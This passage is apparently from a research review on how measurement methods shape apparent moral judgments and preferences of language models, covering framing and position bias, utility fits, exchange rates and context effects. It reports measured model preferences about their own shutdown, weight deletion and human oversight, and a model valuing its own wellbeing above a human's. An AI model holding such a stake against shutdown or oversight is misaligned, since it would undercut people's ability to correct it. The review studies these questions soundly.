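Huang provides a simple equation for the effect of a yes/no question. In each of Huang's dilemmas, one course of action breaks a moral rule for the greater good. Huang estimated how far a model leans towards that course, θ, without using yes/no questions. The model rated the acceptability of both courses under 24 combinations of scale and wording, and the difference between the average ratings gave a figure between −1 and 1. Huang then asked whether the model approved of the greater-good course and, separately, whether it opposed it. The probability that an answer favours the greater-good course is

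P = σ((θ ± m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here *m* is the pull of the frame, meaning how strongly the form of the question favours one answer. For the pull of the answer words, a positive *m* favours "yes" and a negative *m* favours "no". The plus sign applies to the "approve" question, where "yes" favours the greater-good course, and the minus sign applies to the "oppose" question, where "no" favours it. The number *s* measures decisiveness. When *s* is small, even a slight lean produces nearly the same answer every time, and when it is large, the answers stay mixed.

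Suppose that s = 0.2 and that a model leans slightly towards the greater-good course (θ = 0.1) but has a stronger pull towards the word "no" (m = −0.3). The table compares this model with one that has the same pull but a stronger leaning.

| | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you approve?": probability of "yes" | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| "Do you oppose?": probability of "no" | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Average of the two | 0.57 | 0.90 |
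| Probability if the frame had no pull | 0.62 | 0.95 |

The model with the slight leaning usually answers "no" to both questions. So it rejects the greater-good course when asked if it approves, and favours that course when asked if it opposes. The verdict flips because the pull is larger than the leaning, which gives θ + m and θ − m opposite signs. At θ = 0.6 the leaning is larger than the pull, and both questions give the same verdict.

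Averaging the probabilities from both frames recovers the direction of the leaning, because in this equation the average is above one half when θ is positive and below one half when it is negative. But the average understates the strength of the leaning, as the last two rows show. A researcher can recover the strength by converting each probability into log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). For the slight leaning, the log-odds are −1 and 2. Their average, 0.5, equals θ/s, and half their difference, −1.5, equals m/s. Separating θ from *s* still requires the ratings.

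Huang measured a total pull of 0.91, on a scale with a maximum of 1, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off. Huang also reversed the printed order of "yes" and "no", which made it possible to split the total into a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever answer came last.

The equation also explains why some tests miss the bias. If a model leans strongly on every dilemma in a test, even a strong frame has little visible effect. GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning off, was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and its answers still barely moved, which is good evidence that this frame does not affect it. Gemini 3 Flash looked equally steady, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and its pull towards "no" partly cancelled a pull towards the first option. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) altered accounts of personal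 conflicts and found that verdicts that spread the blame flipped 2.7 times more often than verdicts that concentrated it, as one would expect if models spread the blame when they are close to undecided.

Huang tested the equation on ten new dilemmas with Claude Haiku 4.5, fixing the predictions before reading any of the yes/no answers. The equation predicted an average pull of −0.44 from the answer words, and the observed average was −0.49. For the order of the options, the predicted average was −0.37 and the observed average was −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. For order, reusing the average from the old dilemmas worked better than the equation. The equation therefore helps explain why verdicts flip, but it can't yet predict which ones will.

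A model's pull towards one answer also depends on how the question is asked. GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning off, showed almost no pull towards either "yes" or "no" when Huang swapped "approve" for "oppose". When letters stood for the two answers, it showed a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, which the yes/no test had hidden. After Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping one verb, the pull towards affirming fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, and a pull of 0.29 towards the word "no" appeared.

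### When averaging hides a fixed answer

Researchers often deal with order effects by *counterbalancing*, which means showing each option in both positions and averaging the results. Won and colleagues show that this average can be misleading. They wrote 18 dilemmas in Korean, each a choice between two values such as loyalty and fairness, and put each one to nine models 40 times, swapping the labels A and B in half the runs. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 40 runs, so it chose each option exactly half the time and looked perfectly balanced on average. Won and colleagues call this *position lock*.

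In Huang's equation, position lock occurs when the pull is so strong that the leaning hardly shows. If θ is 0.1 and *s* is 0.2 as before, but the pull is 1.5, the two probabilities are 0.9997 and 0.0009, and their average is 0.5003. This average differs from 0.5 only in the fourth decimal place, so a researcher would need tens of thousands of replies to detect the direction of the leaning.

The problem matters most when researchers use the averages to measure how committed a model is. Won and colleagues examine an index that is 0 when a model chooses each option half the time on every dilemma and 1 when it always chooses the same option in each dilemma. DeepSeek V4 Flash favoured the same letter under both labellings on all 18 dilemmas, but its score of 0.06 would normally suggest that it had almost no preferences. Opus 4.8 favoured the same letter under both labellings on 11 dilemmas and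 scored 0.34.

Some of these matches are due to chance. An indifferent model would have the same majority letter under both labellings on about six of the 18 dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 5 had nine matches, so it could be indifferent. Opus's 11 would be unlikely for an indifferent model, and DeepSeek's 18 would be practically impossible.

Won and colleagues then changed how they connected to the models and allowed them to reason. DeepSeek's score rose to 0.63 and Opus's to 0.64, and each favoured the same letter on only four dilemmas. Opus's score had already risen to 0.66 when they switched from Anthropic's command-line program to a direct connection with reasoning still off, so reasoning was not the whole cause. They do not treat the higher scores as the models' true values, and they recommend reporting how often the letter stays the same alongside any measure of commitment.

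They also found a false case of position lock in their own data. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 often declined to choose, with replies such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". Their software recorded a letter from these refusals as a choice, so Haiku appeared locked on that dilemma until they corrected the extraction rule.

Order can also change how a model ranks moral violations. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two violations was worse, using seven kinds of violation at six levels of severity. They then reversed the order of each pair. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, this changed the ranking or how the choices failed to form one. The count includes changes as small as two neighbouring violations trading places, but some were large. In one of Grok's rankings, physical harm fell from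 the worst violation to the second least bad.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged over orders and severity levels, four of the five models produced tidy, nearly identical rankings, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. These matched none of the models' individual rankings, and Wasson and colleagues call them an artefact of averaging. That seems too harsh on averaging over the two orders, which removes the effect of position in Huang's equation. Averaging over severity is harder to defend, because a model may reasonably rank mild violations differently from severe ones. The published averages combine both, so they don't show how much each contributed to the tidy rankings.

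Averaging over formats is most useful when a study is about something other than format. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed morally relevant details of dilemmas, for example by making the hostages the decision-maker's own family. They put every version to 22 models in three question forms and two orders, with ten repeats of each, and averaged the answers. Most of the changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break a moral rule. By comparison, a change in wording raised GPT-4o's yes answers to the trolley problem by 86 points. This extreme case isn't comparable with an average over many dilemmas, but it shows how easily an uncontrolled change of format could obscure an effect of 5 to 15 points.

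### Longer and more open answers

Most tests require a one-word or one-letter answer, while people who use these models often receive several paragraphs. Nair and Wang (2026), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values that models show in short and long answers to 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps taking your food. For the short answers, the model chose one of two actions, each linked to a set of values. A rating method designed to estimate players' skill from their teams' results then estimated how much the model favoured each value. For the long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values it preferred. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and values that appeared earlier scored higher.

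The two sets of scores correlated only weakly in all five model families. The scoring changed along with the response length, so this does not show that length changes a model's verdict. A model's choice between actions might disagree with the order in which it lists arguments even if both answers were equally long. A model may also list an argument first because it is the obvious one.

Comparing the long answers with each other is more informative, since Nair and Wang scored them all the same way. Scores from 10 and 20 arguments agreed with each other better than either agreed with scores from 5. Some of the disagreement is ordinary variation between runs, which was especially large for the model OLMo. Alignment training made short and long answers somewhat more consistent with each other, but it did not reliably do the same for long answers of different lengths. All the models had fewer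 than 10 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models most people use.

In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026) found that models gave less weight to protective values, such as avoiding harm, and more to personal ones, such as the user's autonomy, when they answered freely than when they answered multiple-choice questions. Their system, ConflictScope, generates situations in which two values conflict, then tests a model on them with both multiple-choice questions and a realistic message from a simulated user, which the model answers in its own words.

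A model that endorses caution on a test may therefore be more permissive with a user. However, the open-ended version also gives the model a user to help instead of a question about what to do, so the shift could come from the freedom to write at length or from the presence of someone who wants something. To separate the two, a study would need to place a multiple-choice question inside the same conversation. Liu and colleagues also found that instructions listing the values in order of priority brought the models' behaviour 14 per cent closer to a target ranking.

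### Questionnaires and scenarios

Some methods of asking give steadier results than others. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used two methods to measure ten values, including security, power and benevolence, in ten models. The first was a standard psychological questionnaire in which the model rated how well each of 40 short descriptions fitted it. The second used 15,000 questions based on 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. Each question offered four possible actions that represented different values.

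Across five versions of the prompt, scores varied by 9.3 per cent of the average score for the questionnaire and 2.5 per cent for the scenarios. This suggests that decisions about concrete situations depend less on the wording of the instructions than self-descriptions do.

But the comparison favours the scenarios in two ways. Each value appeared as an option in about 6,000 of the scenario questions, while the questionnaire had an average of four items per value. An average over thousands of choices can stay the same while many individual choices change, as a political score can. The questionnaire prompts also differed in more than style. One replaced "like me" with "aligned with my approach", and another told the model to answer as if it were an individual reflecting on its internal state.

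A steady method may also be measuring something other than values. All ten models had almost identical value profiles in the scenarios, with correlations of 0.99 or higher, possibly because some of the options were better advice than others. In a question about a separated couple, for example, the choices included proposing a meeting to clarify their agreement and using one's position as a parent to insist on being consulted. A model that always picked the most sensible action would get steady scores for ten values without weighing any of them. The correlation between the models' questionnaire scores and their scenario scores was only 0.32, so scores from one method are a poor guide to scores from the other.

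## How much of a measured preference comes from the method of asking

How much of a measured preference comes from the method of asking matters most when models are forced to choose between outcomes. Studies using these forced choices have produced some of the most alarming claims about models' values.

### From choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which ranged from "You receive a kayak" to a fall in global poverty. They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". They asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order, and used the share of answers for an outcome as the probability that the model prefers it.

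To turn these probabilities into a scale, they used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity that follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Every comparison draws one value for each outcome, and the higher value wins. The probability that a language model picks *x* over *y* is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

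where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. Suppose that three outcomes have means of 1, 0 and −0.5 and that each has a variance of 0.5, which makes the denominator 1. The first beats the second 84 per cent of the time, since Φ(1) = 0.84, and the second beats the third 69 per cent of the time. The formula then predicts that the first will beat the third 93 per cent of the time, and a researcher can check that prediction by asking.

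A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices. With 500 outcomes, there are 1,000 numbers to estimate and 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the model to 8,965 of these pairs and judged it by how often it predicted the preferred outcome in pairs they had left out.

### From utilities to exchange rates

An *exchange rate* is how much of one outcome a model's choices imply it would trade for another. To calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues included outcomes with different numbers of people and fitted a curve for each country:

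U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here *N* is the number of lives, *a* is how steeply utility rises with that number, and *b* is the utility of a single life. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of the numbers of lives that have equal utility. If *a* is the same for both countries, one life in the first is worth exp((b₁ − b₂)/a) lives in the second.

Dividing by *a* can make a slight preference look enormous. If the two values of *b* differ by 0.35, one life in the favoured country is worth two in the other when the slope *a* is 0.5, but 33 when it is 0.1. A model whose answers depend little on the number of lives will therefore produce extreme exchange rates even if it barely favours one country.

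Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that the same model may deny ranking countries if asked outright, and they regard these exchange rates as values that only a large set of choices can reveal.

### The case for coherent values

Mazeika and colleagues argue that these utilities describe something real because the models' choices are consistent with one another. One sign of this is that the larger models' preferences rarely formed cycles, in which a model prefers one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Random answers would produce a cycle in about a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent.

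The fitted utilities also predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting. They correctly predicted 92.0 per cent of these choices for GPT-4o, against 50.3 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random. Accuracy was higher for more capable models, and its correlation with their scores on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, was 0.76.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini kept the same utilities when the prompt changed. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, reworded the question, and replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue". They also put the questions after long records of software work. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. This is good evidence that the results don't depend on the particular wording, at least for these two models.

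But every version still made the model choose one of two outcomes. Any rule that the model applies consistently to such choices will give a good fit, even if it applies the rule only when forced to choose. Open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, were a better check. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That suggests the utilities carry over to open questions to some extent, although the models were still choosing a single favourite.

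Models sometimes gave the same letter in both orders, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow it. GPT-4o, for example, always answered "A" when the choice was between $3,000 and a car, but chose according to the content when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Counting such cases as an even split made the fitted utilities more accurate for many models. The example fits Huang's equation equally well, because a bias towards "A" would also determine the answer only when the options are close in value. In both accounts the model has no strong preference between the car and $3,000, so averaging does little harm here.

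### A neutral option

If models use a fixed letter to express indifference, they should choose a neutral answer when one is offered. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this in *Randomness, Not Representation* with the 11 countries from the exchange-rate study. They asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in every pair of countries, in both directions, three times each. One version used a four-point scale on which every answer favoured one country, and the other used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle.

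GPT-4o's answers on the four-point scale produced a ranking of countries, but on the five-point scale it chose "No preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. Khan and colleagues conclude that the answers came largely from how they asked the question, and they warn against treating the ranking as a deeply held bias.

Khan and colleagues averaged ratings, while Mazeika and colleagues derived exchange rates from fitted curves, so the later experiment does not reproduce the original calculation. An average rating can show that GPT-4o favoured some countries, but not whether it would trade two lives for one or ten for one. Khan and colleagues also used two scales instead of the original choice between "A" and "B". Their comparison of the two scales is still sound because they scored both in the same way.

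In a test of five models on 180 questions from international opinion surveys, reversing the order of the options or asking for the text of an option instead of its number often moved the average answer by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between countries in the human data. In a hiring task based on pairs of cover letters, asking the models for reasons before the rating also changed which cultural style they favoured.

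### Is neutrality an evasion?

A defender of the exchange rates can reply that GPT-4o's neutrality is itself an artefact of training. Developers train models not to rank people by nationality, so GPT-4o may have learned to answer "No preference" to avoid the subject, and the forced choice may reveal a preference that this answer hides. GPT-4o's answer never varies, which is consistent with this explanation.

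The abstention study by Mahajan and colleagues offers a way to test the reply. If models chose neutral answers merely to avoid hard questions, the comparisons they did answer would be no more informative than the rest. A ranking from those comparisons would be noisier, because it would use fewer answers, and should predict the models' decisions in dilemmas less well.

Models' abstract comparisons predicted their choices in dilemmas better when the models could abstain from the comparisons. When they had to choose in both settings, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely from model to model. When they could abstain in the abstract comparisons but not in the dilemmas, the correlation rose markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. It also tended to be higher in more capable models under this condition, with a rank correlation of 0.58 between capability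 and the strength of the match across 16 models. The most likely explanation is that models abstained mainly where their preferences were weak, and that forcing an answer had added noise to the ranking.

When the models could abstain in the dilemmas as well, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below. Too few decisive answers remained for a reliable ranking, so the drop doesn't mean that their values reversed.

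Mahajan and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against treating neutrality as evasion in general, but they can't settle the case of GPT-4o and the countries. If a model is neutral in every comparison, there are no decisive answers to examine, and true indifference would look the same as a trained refusal to rank. One useful test would be a task that involves nationality without asking about it, such as dividing a relief budget between similar disasters in two countries. If the forced ranking predicted the division, that would be a reason to take the ranking seriously. Without such evidence, the ranking only shows what GPT-4o does when it can't call two lives equal, which is a much narrower finding than a bias about the value of lives.

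Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own ranking of values as an instruction before presenting the dilemmas. If the ranking summarised the priorities that already guided the model's decisions, the correlation between ranking and decisions should have changed little or risen. Instead, it fell for many models, and consistently for the Claude family. The instruction may have interfered with the models' reasoning, but the result casts some doubt on whether a ranking from abstract choices describes what drives a model's decisions.

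### Five instruments, the same outcomes

Khan and colleagues showed that one change of format can matter, but not how much of a typical measurement depends on the method. Hung (2026) tried to estimate that share in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*. Earlier studies had disagreed. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, found coherent preferences, whereas Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) found them in only 10.4 per cent of the combinations of model and category they tested. These studies used different models, outcomes and instruments, so nobody could tell which difference caused the disagreement.

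Hung kept the models and outcomes the same and changed only the instrument. The 15 outcomes all concerned the model itself, including shutdown, deletion of its weights, repetitive work and human oversight. Eight models faced every outcome through five instruments, with five repeats of each:

- a forced choice between two outcomes, in the wording used by Mazeika and colleagues
- a points game in which the model could collect more points by accepting an outcome, whose intensity rose in numbered steps until the model stopped taking the points
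- the same game with the steps described in words
- a direct request for the rate at which the model would trade one outcome for another
- a request to predict its own answer to a forced choice it was about to face

Hung analysed the scores with *generalisability theory*, a method from psychological testing that splits the variation in scores by source. If GPT's scores show more aversion to shutdown than Gemini's under every instrument, the method attributes the difference to the combination of model and outcome. If GPT's scores show more aversion than Gemini's in the forced choice but less in the points game, it attributes the difference to the combination of model, instrument and outcome. Three models did not give enough usable answers, so the results below cover the other five.

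| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: a ranking common to all models and instruments | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Instrument and outcome: rankings that change with the instrument in the same way for all models | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model and outcome: a model's own ranking, stable across instruments | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Model, instrument and outcome: a model's own ranking, specific to one instrument | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
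| Differences between repeats | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

Only the two parts that involve the model can distinguish one model's preferences from another's. They total 0.2242, and the part specific to one instrument makes up 0.1963 of that, or 87.6 per cent. This is Hung's main result, and it means that most of the apparent difference between models' preferences changes with the instrument. The 87.6 per cent is a share of these two parts, not of all the variation in the scores.

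Some of this share could arise by chance, because a small number of noisy answers will make instruments appear to disagree even when they measure the same thing. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model answered all five instruments from one fixed set of preferences. The share averaged 0.278 in these simulations and exceeded 0.365 in only 5 per cent of them. The highest value was 0.442, about half the share in the real study.

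Only similar methods of asking gave similar results. The average ranking of outcomes from the forced choice correlated at 0.99 with the ranking from self-prediction, and the two points games correlated at 0.86 with each other. The forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with the numbered points game and at −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung wrote part of the wording for the verbal game and admits that a reversed scale there could explain the negative correlation. That would not explain the 0.01 correlation with the numbered game.

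### Why 38 instruments

The same variances give an estimate of how many instruments a reliable measurement would need. The *generalisability coefficient*, G, is the share of the variation in a model's measured ranking that would reappear with a new set of similar instruments and repeats:

G = V_mo / (V_mo + V_mio/n + V_r/(n·k))

Here V_mo is the variance for model and outcome, V_mio is the variance for model, instrument and outcome, and V_r is the variance between repeats. The number of instruments is *n* and the number of repeats is *k*. With five of each, the calculation is

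G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348

Psychologists conventionally ask for a reliability of 0.80 when a test will inform a decision about an individual. To reach it, the two error terms must add up to no more than 0.006975, a quarter of V_mo. With n instruments and five repeats of each, they add up to (0.1963 + 0.3279/5)/n, or 0.2619/n, so a study would need about 38 instruments.

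Extra repeats can't make up for a lack of instruments. With one instrument and one repeat, G is 0.051. With unlimited repeats of that instrument, G would still be at most 0.124 (0.0279/0.2242), because repeats don't average out the variance specific to the instrument.

The figure of 38 is a rough projection. When Hung removed one model, one instrument or a group of four unusual outcomes, the share specific to one instrument ranged from 77.7 to 93.4 per cent. Even with unlimited repeats, about 14 instruments would be needed at the low end of that range and 57 at the high end. The projection also assumes that new instruments would differ about as much as these five do. Thirty-eight variations on the forced choice would not meet that assumption, because they would give similar results and still miss what the points games measure.

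### What limits the estimate

Hung had to rescale the scores because a utility, a stopping point and a trading rate have no common unit. Rescaling gave every combination of model and instrument the same average and spread. The study can therefore compare how models rank the 15 outcomes, but not how accepting each model is of them overall or how strong its preferences are. Rescaling can also magnify noise. Gemini's answer was exactly zero on 96 per cent of the trading-rate questions, and rescaling stretched the little remaining variation until it counted as much as a full ranking from another instrument. Magnified noise can't be the main cause of the result, because removing any single instrument left the share above 81 per cent.

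The exclusions are harder to assess. Only 158 of the 3,000 scores were missing, but the method needs a complete set, so the analysis leaves out Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes. Claude refused 18.4 per cent of the questions and answered zero to every trading-rate question that Hung could score. Hermes often reached the length limit before it gave an answer. The results therefore cover only five models, which answered almost every question.

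Those five models had similar preferences, with average rankings that correlated with one another at between 0.62 and 0.95. This similarity raises the 87.6 per cent figure, because the calculation attributes only stable differences between models to the models themselves. If all five had identical preferences, the instrument's share would be 100 per cent even if the instruments disagreed only slightly. A fairer test includes the ranking that the models have in common. In that test, the part that changes with the instrument is 0.3124 and the stable part is 0.1883, so the instrument accounts for about 62 per cent of the variation. That is still most of it, but preferences that survive a change of method could account for considerably more than the 87.6 per cent figure suggests.

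The results for single outcomes support the same conclusion. Keeping or losing human oversight had a coefficient of 0.894, because the models differed on it and the differences were mostly consistent across instruments. The coefficients for attitudes to criticism and to the properties of a successor model also exceeded 0.70. The coefficient was zero for weight deletion, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation and memory between conversations. This means that the instruments revealed no stable differences between these five models on those outcomes, though the models may still care about them.

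Each of these figures is uncertain because the study tested only five models, which Hung chose for convenience instead of sampling from a wider population. The study also ran on a single day, in one language and one deployment context, and none of its instruments made a model act on its choice.

### Coherence tests that point both ways

Hung's results concern agreement between instruments. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests whether preferences are coherent within the forced choice itself, where the case made by Mazeika and colleagues is strongest. It takes 100 of the original outcomes and adds three better and three worse versions of each. One of the resulting seven-step ladders runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before.

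When Ajayi and colleagues asked models to compare two steps of the same ladder, a series of outcomes ordered from worse to better, the models chose the better step 97.3 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then had the models compare every step with 30 unrelated outcomes, such as saving one alligator from death. Models should choose a better step over an unrelated outcome at least as often as they choose a worse step over it. Across 16 model configurations, the rate at which models chose the step rose or stayed level along the whole ladder in only 59.5 per cent of cases.

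Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated the coherence of models' values. But their test is very strict. A drop in winning rate from 90 to 85 per cent between steps counts as a failure, even though the model prefers both steps to the alligator and its preferences contain no cycle. A model can also pass by ignoring the differences between steps. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 80.1 per cent with reasoning on, but its winning rates were notably flat along the ladders. GLM-4.5 Base, a model without alignment training, passed in only 10.1 per cent of cases, even though its winning rates closely followed a rising trend.

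The paper's own check on held-out comparisons gave a more favourable result. For about 95 per cent of ladders, a simple formula predicted the models' choices better when it used the outcomes' actual positions on the ladder than when those positions were shuffled. So the models did respond to how good an outcome was, but not consistently enough to keep every step in order.

These results are a more serious problem for the claim that coherence grows with scale. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed in 25.3 per cent of cases, the middle one in 54.1 and the largest in 41.3. Reasoning raised all three, to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 per cent, so the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. But with reasoning, GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score fell from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. Developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard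 to isolate.

Wang and colleagues required models to carry out the tasks they chose. Preference cycles became rarer as capability increased, with a correlation of −0.67 across 20 models choosing which questions to answer. More capable models also had stronger preferences. This is evidence that the original finding about scale extends beyond hypothetical outcomes.

Part of the trend may come from position bias. When Wang and colleagues removed the models that strongly favoured one position, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. For professional tasks it was only −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 models. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all models because they consider a model that contradicts itself incoherent, whatever the cause. Mazeika and colleagues treat the same habit of repeating a letter as harmless indifference and average it out. A model's measured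 coherence therefore depends partly on how researchers choose to score this habit.

Wang and colleagues also describe two 2026 studies that found weaker evidence of ordered preferences. Yamin and colleagues found that the preferences models revealed through their choices were only moderately coherent. Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect, which is surprising if the preferences guide what models do.

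### Ratings, choices and free text

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of methods, and its findings are less pessimistic than Hung's. It used 35 model configurations and 5,144 situations from four collections. The models rated responses one at a time, chose between responses that expressed conflicting values, and answered in their own words. Later, they chose between their own earlier answer and alternatives that the researchers had written.

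In ten of the 17 configurations that gave usable data on behaviour, the link between a model's ratings and its choices in conflicts held across the collections. All 17 tended to prefer their own earlier answers, which suggests some continuity between what a model writes and what it later picks, but the position of the options also affected their choices. The pattern of values carried over best from ratings to conflict choices and less well to free text.

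Chetvergov and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't support a single set of values independent of the scoring method. They therefore publish a separate profile for each method instead of combining them, according to *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models. The comparison covers only models with downloadable weights because part of it examines the models' internal activity.

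The contrast with Hung's near-zero correlations may come from the subject matter. Chetvergov and colleagues studied general human values, which appear in many of the texts models are trained on, while Hung asked about the models' own shutdown, memory and working conditions. Models may have more settled answers about honesty or security than about the deletion of their weights. The methods also differ. Chetvergov and colleagues compared rating a response with choosing between two responses, and these are more alike than Hung's forced choice and points game.

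A model's ratings and choices can agree without either predicting what it does in a task. *GYROval* cites an experiment by Kovač and colleagues in which models answered questions about their values and then took part in a donation task. The correlation between their answers and their behavior in the task was below 0.3.

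## What makes a change of prompt a change of context

In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung changed the instrument and kept the deployment context fixed. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, did roughly the opposite by putting the same forced choices inside different writing tasks. They concluded that models' preferences depend on the task. This conclusion matters only if changing the writing task is a different kind of change from reordering the options, and researchers disagree about which changes of prompt count as changes of context.

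### One choice, five tasks

The study has five deployment contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a script for a vlog (a video diary) and a "neutral" prompt with no writing task. An opening line such as "You are writing a reddit post" gives the task, and a line after the options tells the model to write the piece and state its preference. The model can write up to 768 tokens before choosing, and it may not declare a tie. Five models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2 million choices.

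About half of these choices were between countries. For every pair from a list of 15, the models chose which had better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people, a more interesting culture, more democracy or a higher life expectancy. In an earlier audit, Kerche, Zook and Graham had found that ChatGPT favours the Global North, roughly the world's richer countries, and had treated this as a built-in feature of the model.

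Trhlik and colleagues compared each model's choices on six questions across ten pairs of contexts, which made 60 tests per model. They call these tests cells. Across all five models, 37 per cent of cells showed a significant shift between the two contexts. Llama 3.1 8B had the fewest, with 15, and Claude had the most, with 33. They then reran the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with reworded prompts and at five other temperatures.

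| Change, on Llama 3.3 70B | Cells that shifted | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 | 3 |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 1.5 |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 7.5 |

At the study's threshold, one test in 20 comes out significant by chance. Chance can therefore explain the temperature result and perhaps the paraphrase result, but not the 22 cells that shifted with context.

However, the only paraphrase tested was a mild one that mostly replaced one verb with another, so that the model "composed" a Reddit post instead of writing it. The contexts also differ in more than the task. In the reworded prompts, the model is told to make its case in the Reddit line but to examine both countries in the school line. A further run addressed this second problem by using the same closing line in every context, so that only the opening line varied. Llama 3.3 70B had to answer immediately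 in this run, and context shifted 41 of the 60 cells.

The number of significant cells is a poor measure of how much a model's preferences changed. Claude's answers about life expectancy shifted in six of the ten pairs of contexts. Among the choices that stayed the same when the order of the countries was swapped, Claude always chose the same country in 104 of the 105 country pairs. All six shifts come from the remaining pair, Saudi Arabia and the United States.

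The gap between North and South is a better measure of size. The table shows how many places higher Llama 3.3 70B ranked the average Northern country than the average Southern one on the four subjective questions. The largest possible gap is 7.5 places.

| Context | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
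| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The vlog differs clearly from the other contexts in both columns. The other four lie within about half a place of one another, and rewording alone moved the neutral figure by 0.27. On this measure, there is good evidence for two contexts in this model, the vlog and everything else. In the individual choices, however, the Reddit post and the school essay differed significantly on vibes and coolness, even though their gaps are identical.

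The vlog result also extends to other models. Each of the five leaned further towards the South in the vlog than it did on average across contexts, and further towards the North under the neutral prompt. Mistral, Qwen and Claude favoured the South overall on the subjective questions, so the direction Kerche and colleagues found in ChatGPT doesn't hold for all models.

### Utilities and exchange rates

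The remaining choices were between 50 outcomes of the kind Mazeika and colleagues used, including sums of money, deaths averted in seven world regions and an AI system gaining computing power. Trhlik and colleagues fitted utilities separately for each context. The rankings correlated at 0.96 on average between contexts, but this average can hide changes among outcomes of similar value, because almost any sensible chooser would produce a high correlation on a list that runs from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Among the human-life outcomes alone, the average correlation was 0.88, and for the two contexts that disagreed most it averaged 0.71 across the models.

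Some of these changes concern safety. In the school essay, for six of the seven regions, Claude ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other contexts. If the two outcomes have nearly equal utilities, a small shift can reverse their order, but a researcher who tested only the school essay would still report a disturbing priority.

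Exchange rates between outcomes moved by an average factor of 2.47 across the five contexts. Trhlik and colleagues calculated each rate by dividing one outcome's utility by another's in each context, then divided the largest of the five rates by the smallest. For each model, they took the median of this ratio over all pairs of outcomes. The 2.47 is the average of the five models' medians, which range from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude.

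This figure has no noise baseline. The largest of five measurements is always at least as big as the smallest, so the ratio exceeds 1 even if context has no effect. Suppose that the true rate is the same in all five contexts and that the logarithm of each measured rate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*. The typical ratio of largest to smallest is then

exp(2.26 × s)

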